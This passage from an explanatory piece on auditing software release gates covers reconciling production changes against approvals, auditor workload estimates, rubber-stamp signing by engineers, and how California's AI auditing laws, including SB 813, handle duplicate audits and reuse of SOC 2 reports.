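The auditor compares the records after the changes have gone live, so reconciliation does not add another signature to the release process. In the example, if the auditor spends an hour on each of the 30 unexplained changes and half an hour on each of 59 sampled records, the work takes about 60 hours a quarter once somebody has written the matching script. The independent record of production is likely to take the most work, but a developer also needs it to find the cause of a fault quickly.

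Signatures are easy for an auditor to inspect, so a company that expects an audit may require more of them, and its engineers may get used to signing without reading what they approve. An auditor can avoid encouraging this by accepting automated test results as evidence and by asking which releases the gate has blocked as well as which it has approved.

Duplicate audits are a separate expense. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws because they would create a state regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national requirements. SB 813 partly answers the Alliance's objection by directing the state to let auditors reuse similar work, such as a SOC 2 report, after checking what it leaves out. For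 release gates, that check should include whether the earlier auditor started from the company's approvals or from the changes made in production.
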